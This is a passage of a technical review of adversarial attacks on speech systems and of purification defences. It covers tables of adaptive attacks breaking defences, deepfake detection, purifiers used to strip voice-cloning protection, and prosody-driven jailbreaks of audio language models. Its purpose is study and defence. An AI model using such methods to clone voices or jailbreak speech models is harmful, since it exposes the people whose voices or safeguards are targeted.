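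#### From labels to transcripts

Randomised smoothing needs one answer to win more than half of the votes, which is much harder with sentences than with digits. If noise leaves each word unchanged 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-word sentence comes out the same in only 60% of the copies. For p to reach 90%, each word would have to stay unchanged 99% of the time. Many sentences would have no majority transcript and so could not be certified.

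Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, adapted the method by aligning the transcripts of several noisy copies and voting on the words. They also used speech enhancement to reduce the damage from the noise. Their strongest version resisted adaptive attacks with inaudible perturbations and failed only at very high distortion. This is experimental evidence, not a certificate. A vote on separate words has no single probability p to put into the formula, because a perturbation can also change how the transcripts line up.

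A certificate for a transcript would also guarantee only that the result of the vote stays the same. If the system transcribes a command incorrectly in an ordinary recording, smoothing can certify the incorrect transcript.

### The strongest test of each audio defence

The table lists the strongest published test found for each main audio defence. The defences' own designers ran most of these tests. The tests use different tasks and measures, so their results cannot be used to rank the defences.

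| Defence | Strongest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WaveGuard with filtering, quantisation or down-sampling | Adaptive targeted attack by Hussain and colleagues | Failed against perturbations 33 to 44 dB below the speech |
| WaveGuard with the mel transformation or LPC | The same attack | Failed against perturbations 15 to 17 dB below the speech |
| Temporal-dependency detection | Adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues | Failed every time |
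| Class-conditional Defense-GAN | BPDA, by its designers | Needed two to three times as many search steps |
| Cyclic Defense-GAN | Attacks unaware of the defence | Word error rate of 7% to 17% |
| VAE or vocoder, speaker identification | Exact gradients, by Joshi and colleagues | About 1% accuracy at a maximum norm of 0.01 |
| Neural codecs, speech recognition | Softened codebook choice, by Prescott and colleagues | Much more damage than under BPDA |
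| WavePurifier | Attacks unaware of the defence | Lower error rates than seven other defences |
| AudioPure, spoken digits | Adjoint gradients, by Wu and colleagues | 84% accuracy |
| AudioPure, speaker verification | Gradients through the purifier, by Bai and colleagues | EER of 10.4% |
| PnP-Diff with two steps, speaker verification | The same attack | EER of 9.35% |
| AudioPure with randomised smoothing, spoken digits | Proof for any perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.25 | 40% certified accuracy |

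## Damage to legitimate audio, and attacks that purification does not address

A purifier that causes slightly more mistakes on ordinary recordings can do more harm overall than it prevents, because attacks are rare. For some tasks, it may also remove the information the system needs.

### Why unusual speech suffers most

A generative purifier makes its input more like its training data. This happens in Defense-GAN through representation error, and in a diffusion model when it estimates what the added noise has covered.

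A simplified case shows who is affected. Suppose that some feature of speech, such as the length of a vowel, has a Gaussian distribution in the training data, with mean m and standard deviation s. The purifier adds noise of standard deviation σ, which gives a noisy value y, and then makes the best possible estimate of the original:

m + k · (y − m), where k = s² / (s² + σ²)

If s and σ are equal, k is 0.5. A speaker at the mean stays there on average, but a speaker three standard deviations away ends up one and a half away. An adversarial shift in the same feature also shrinks by half. The purifier can't shrink the shift without also shrinking the speaker's deviation, because both are departures from the mean.

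Purifiers can still be useful because k differs between features. Where natural speech hardly varies, say with s a tenth of σ, k is about 1% and a perturbation almost disappears. Where speech varies widely, k is close to 1 and both the speech and the perturbation survive. The people at risk are those whose speech is unusual in a way few training speakers shared, perhaps because of an accent or a speech impairment. Adding more such speakers to the training data raises s for those features, which helps these users but also lets more of a perturbation through.

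### Clean and noisy speech

Bai and colleagues provide the broadest comparison on clean audio. The table gives the EER on genuine recordings in speaker verification. For 1,000 clean LibriSpeech recordings, it also gives Whisper's WER and a neural network's prediction of how highly listeners would rate the sound.

| Processing | Verification EER | WER | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 3.88% | 4.18 |
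| Noise of 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.20% | 2.00 |
| AudioPure, 1 step | 2.90% | 3.20% | 2.01 |
| SpeechTokenizer codec | 2.50% | 3.10% | 3.89 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30% | 6.58% | 0.47 |
| PnP-Diff, 1 step | 1.75% | 3.14% | 2.34 |
| PnP-Diff with trained denoiser | 2.35% | 4.83% | 3.63 |

The three measures often conflict. SpeechTokenizer keeps the words and most of the sound quality but doubles the verification error, so it must lose some of what distinguishes one voice from another. PnP-Diff's trained denoiser improves the sound but increases transcription errors by about half. Most of the processed recordings have a lower WER than the originals, which is odd, since noise should not make speech clearer. Whisper sometimes repeats or invents text, and a few such transcripts of the originals could explain the difference.

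LibriSpeech's audiobooks are easy to transcribe. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, also processed noisy but unattacked recordings. Mild random noise, about 15 dB below the speech, raised the WER of VibeVoice-ASR, a recent open-source recogniser, from 1.4% to 3.9%. Two speech enhancers, networks designed to remove ordinary noise, lowered it to 1.7% and 1.1%. Quantisation lowered it to 3.0%, but down-sampling raised it to 5.3%, the mel transformation to 6.6% and AudioPure to 8.7%, more than double the WER without processing.

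Even a good enhancer can make some recognisers less accurate. The same two enhancers raised Whisper's WER on the noisy recordings from 1.3% to 3.0% and 2.5%.

Neither comparison gives separate results for accented speech or overlapping voices, where the argument above predicts the most damage. Esmaeilpour and colleagues reported that their Sobolev and RSD-GAN defences had trouble with several speakers, but those results cover only one family of purifiers.

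### Deepfake detection

What counts as damage depends on the task. A voice assistant must recognise the words but can usually tolerate changes to the speaker's voice, while many speaker verification systems rely on the voice and not the words. A deepfake detector, which decides whether speech is genuine or synthetic, relies on faint artefacts left by the speech synthesiser. A purifier trained only on natural speech may remove these artefacts as it would an adversarial perturbation, because neither belongs to natural speech. This may help the deepfake pass as genuine, even if the attacker has added no perturbation.

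Kayhan and Yan tackle this problem in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, from October 2026. Their attacker starts with a deepfake that the detector would catch and adds a perturbation to make it pass. Their defence, DGAP, uses an image diffusion model that they fine-tuned on spectrograms of both genuine and synthetic speech, so that the purifier has also learned what synthetic speech looks like. It processes a recording v as follows:

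1. Compute s(v), the detector's score for how genuine the recording seems.
2. Purify the recording lightly to get v′, and compute the gap s(v) − s(v′).
3. If the gap is below a threshold, keep the detector's decision on the original recording.
4. Otherwise, purify the original strongly and run the detector on the result.

Light purification should disrupt a perturbation and sharply lower the score, but hardly change the score of genuine speech or an ordinary deepfake. The threshold for the gap between the scores before and after purification is μ + γσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap on unattacked recordings, and γ controls how readily the system purifies. Steps 1 to 3 resemble WaveGuard, but compare scores instead of transcripts.

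Kayhan and Yan tested three detectors on 600 deepfakes and 600 genuine recordings from the standard ASVspoof 2019 dataset. Their three white-box attacks did not account for the defence. Each cell gives the EER without an attack, then the mean EER over the three attacks, in per cent.

| Defence | AASIST | RawGAT-ST | Res-TSSDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 / 52.6 | 1.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 48.7 |
| Quantisation | 4.1 / 5.5 | 2.2 / 14.6 | 8.3 / 28.1 |
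| Down-sampling | 2.7 / 16.0 | 2.7 / 26.8 | 3.0 / 31.5 |
| LPC | 2.8 / 37.5 | 1.8 / 20.9 | 4.5 / 46.0 |
| Added noise | 9.8 / 26.9 | 1.7 / 22.6 | 24.4 / 30.0 |
| Diffusion on every recording | 4.1 / 8.4 | 3.2 / 8.1 | 4.5 / 25.2 |
| WavePurifier | 3.8 / 9.3 | 3.5 / 8.2 | 4.3 / 23.7 |
| DGAP | 1.8 / 3.8 | 1.7 / 3.5 | 2.8 / 18.8 |

Purifying every recording by diffusion removed much of the attacks' effect, but it raised the error rate on unattacked recordings to between 2 and 3.5 times its original level. DGAP kept the equal error rate (EER) on unattacked recordings within 0.7 percentage points of the EER without a defence, and had the lowest average EER under attack with all three detectors.

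In a further experiment on AASIST, Kayhan and Yan purified every recording and increased the strength from 160 to 280 diffusion steps. The EER rose from 1.9% to 6.3% without an attack and from 20.8% to 24.4% under one of the attacks, so stronger purification made attacked deepfakes harder to tell from genuine speech. When DGAP selected which recordings to purify at 280 steps, the EER was 2.3% without an attack and 9.3% under that attack. The attacked deepfakes mostly received the same strong purification in both cases, so most of the improvement probably came from leaving genuine recordings alone. This suggests that strong purification had been making genuine speech look synthetic.

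The test favours DGAP in one respect, because Kayhan and Yan chose its settings using the same three attacks on other recordings. They also did not test a purifier trained only on natural speech, so it is unclear how much the synthetic training examples helped. With Res-TSSDNet, DGAP strongly purified 24% of unattacked recordings. An ordinary recording took 8 to 15 seconds to process on a workstation graphics card, depending on the detector.

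An attacker who knows about DGAP can try to keep the gap just below the threshold. Under an adaptive attack using BPDA and EOT, DGAP flagged about a third of attacked deepfakes, down from more than 90%. The EER was 25.0% with AASIST and 13.3% with RawGAT-ST, compared with 64.2% and 23.3% without a defence. Simple quantisation gave a lower EER with AASIST, 16.7%. The attack took only 20 gradient steps and relied on BPDA, so a stronger one could well raise these EERs.

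### Voice cloning, where the attacker purifies

Voice-cloning models can imitate a person from a few seconds of speech. Protection tools such as AntiFake add an adversarial perturbation to a recording before its owner posts it online, so that a cloning model extracts the wrong voice. A fraudster can try to remove the perturbation by purifying the recording before cloning the voice.

Fan, Chen and colleagues tested this response in *De-AntiFake*, using recordings of 25 LibriSpeech speakers, three protection tools and six cloning models. They kept only the cases in which a clone made from the unprotected recording fooled at least one of two speaker verification systems, which left 739 clones. The table gives the percentage of clones that one of these systems accepted as the real speaker, so higher figures mean more success for the fraudster. PhonePuRe is Fan and colleagues' own purifier.

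| Purifier | AntiFake | AttackVC | VoiceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| WaveGuard, mel transformation | 10.5 | 21.6 | 12.5 |
| SpeakerGuard | 14.6 | 39.4 | 16.3 |
| DualPure | 1.1 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| WavePurifier | 29.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 |
| AudioPure | 45.1 | 77.7 | 71.2 |
| PhonePuRe | 76.2 | 86.1 | 83.0 |

None of these perturbations was designed to survive purification, and AudioPure removed enough of most of them for the cloning to work. This is consistent with its results in speech and speaker recognition against attackers who did not know about it. In voice cloning, however, removing the perturbation harms the person it was meant to protect.

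DualPure often made the clones less convincing than they were without purification. Its designers built it for spoken commands, and it uses a spectrogram with only 32 mel bands. According to Fan and colleagues, that is enough to tell commands apart but not to rebuild a voice, since cloning models typically use 80 bands or more.

#### Repairing the purifier's damage

Existing purifiers also distorted voices in a way that fits the pull towards typical speech. Cloning models represent each voice as a vector called an embedding. Purification moved the embeddings of different speakers closer together and left each recording's embedding some distance from that of its clean original. Fan and colleagues also describe the purified recordings as muffled, with noticeable artefacts.

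PhonePuRe tries to undo this damage with a second stage. The first stage is much like AudioPure, with three diffusion steps. The second is another diffusion model, trained on pairs of clean recordings and their purified versions to restore the clean ones. Its training needs no protected recordings, because protected and clean recordings have similar embeddings after the first stage.

The second stage also uses a transcript, which software aligns with the recording to find when each phoneme, or basic speech sound, occurs. The model then uses each phoneme's average spectrogram as a guide to what the recording should contain. This works because the protective perturbations target the speaker's voice and leave the words largely intact.

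Averaged over the three protections, the verification system accepted 64.6% of clones after the first stage alone, 37.1% after the second alone, and 81.8% after both. Without the phoneme guide, it accepted 78.6%, so most of the improvement came from learning to reverse the purifier's distortions. In a listening test with 20 people, clones made after PhonePuRe also sounded more like the real speaker than those made after existing purifiers.

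Fan and colleagues give one of the few breakdowns by type of speaker. After AudioPure, the system accepted 67.7% of clones of men's voices and 60.3% of women's. After PhonePuRe, the rates were 85.6% and 79.6%. These gaps may be chance, since there were only nine men and 16 women, but Fan and colleagues suggest that women's voices contain more high-frequency information, which is harder to separate from the perturbation. In a small test on Russian speech, the system accepted 93.3% of clones after the first stage and 98.1% after both, even though both stages had been trained on English.

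#### Can protection survive purification?

Fan and colleagues also tried to design protection that would survive PhonePuRe, using BPDA with up to 15 EOT runs or adjoint gradients through the first stage. The verification system still accepted more than 80% of the clones. Better gradients might produce better protection, as they produced better attacks on image purifiers.

But the protector also cannot change a perturbation once someone has downloaded the recording, while a fraudster can wait for a better purifier. This reverses the usual order, in which the purifier's designer has to commit first.

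### Attacks with nothing unnatural to remove

All these attacks add a signal that does not belong in natural speech. An attacker can instead change the pitch, rhythm or emotion of a voice, or say a malicious command aloud. Natural speech varies widely in all these respects, so k in the formula above is close to 1 and a purifier should leave these features largely unchanged.

If a voice on television says "unlock the front door", a perfect purifier would return the sentence unchanged, and WaveGuard would get the same transcript before and after its transformation. The recogniser has made no mistake, so a defence that corrects recognition errors can't help. The system would need a different check, such as verifying that the speaker lives there or asking for confirmation before unlocking a door.

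*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) studies attempts to make language models that accept speech comply with unsafe requests by changing only how the words are spoken, for instance with more emotion, authority or speed. A purifier that flattened an urgent or angry voice might weaken this attack, but it would also remove the cues an emotion classifier needs and alter the speech of people who really are upset.

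Changes in speed can also cause recognition errors. When Zhang and colleagues tried random speed changes of up to 20% as a defence, VibeVoice-ASR's WER on slightly noisy speech rose from 3.9% to 57.5%. Shifting the pitch by up to four semitones had almost no effect. People's speaking rates often differ by 20%, so faults in the processing may have caused much of the damage. If the speed itself was responsible, an attacker could garble a transcript by changing the speed, without adding any signal for a purifier to remove.

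### Speech-language models

Many newer recognisers and speech-language models use a speech tokenizer, a network that converts sound into vectors or discrete units for a language model to process. Zhang and colleagues attack this first stage. Their attack, T-SemAttack, looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

Σₖ cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(x + δ))

where each fₖ is one of four ways of representing speech, including Whisper's encoder. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The attack needs no access to the target model, because perturbations that disrupt these representations tend to disrupt those of other models too. Although Zhang and colleagues call it a semantic attack, it does add a signal. The perturbation can peak at about 1,000 in 16-bit units, and 20 listeners rated the sound quality at only 3.0 out of 5.

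T-SemAttack raised the WER of Qwen2-Audio, a speech-language model, from 3.0% to 97.3% on one set of recordings. On 100 questions about audio, it lowered the average quality of four models' answers from 7.6 to 5.5, as scored by another language model. Zhang and colleagues did not put a purifier in front of any of these four models.

Zhang and colleagues tested purification on speech recognisers. Under T-SemAttack, VibeVoice-ASR had a word error rate of 103.9% without a defence. Quantisation reduced it to 73.4%, the mel transformation to 59.0%, down-sampling to 55.8%, and the two speech enhancers to 42.9% and 37.8%. AudioPure did best, at 21.6%, but it had done much worse than the enhancers on ordinary noisy speech, so it probably introduced some of the remaining errors itself. Zhang and colleagues call these defences adaptive, but they did not optimise T-SemAttack against any of them, so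 an attacker who took AudioPure into account could probably do more damage.

Their own remedy builds the cleaning into the tokenizer. They trained a tokenizer called ROSETok to give noisy speech nearly the same representation as clean speech, then fine-tuned it on 2,000 recordings attacked with T-SemAttack. To test it, they fed its output to a small language model that had to identify the intent of spoken commands. The table gives the scores, and higher is better. StableToken is an earlier tokenizer designed to withstand noise.

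| Tokenizer | Clean | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, fine-tuned on attacks | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken was almost perfectly robust to random noise but not to an adversarial perturbation. Fine-tuning improved ROSETok's score under attack by 15.5 points but lowered its score on ordinary noise by 3.6 points. The fine-tuning and the test used the same attack, so the improvement may not extend to other attacks.
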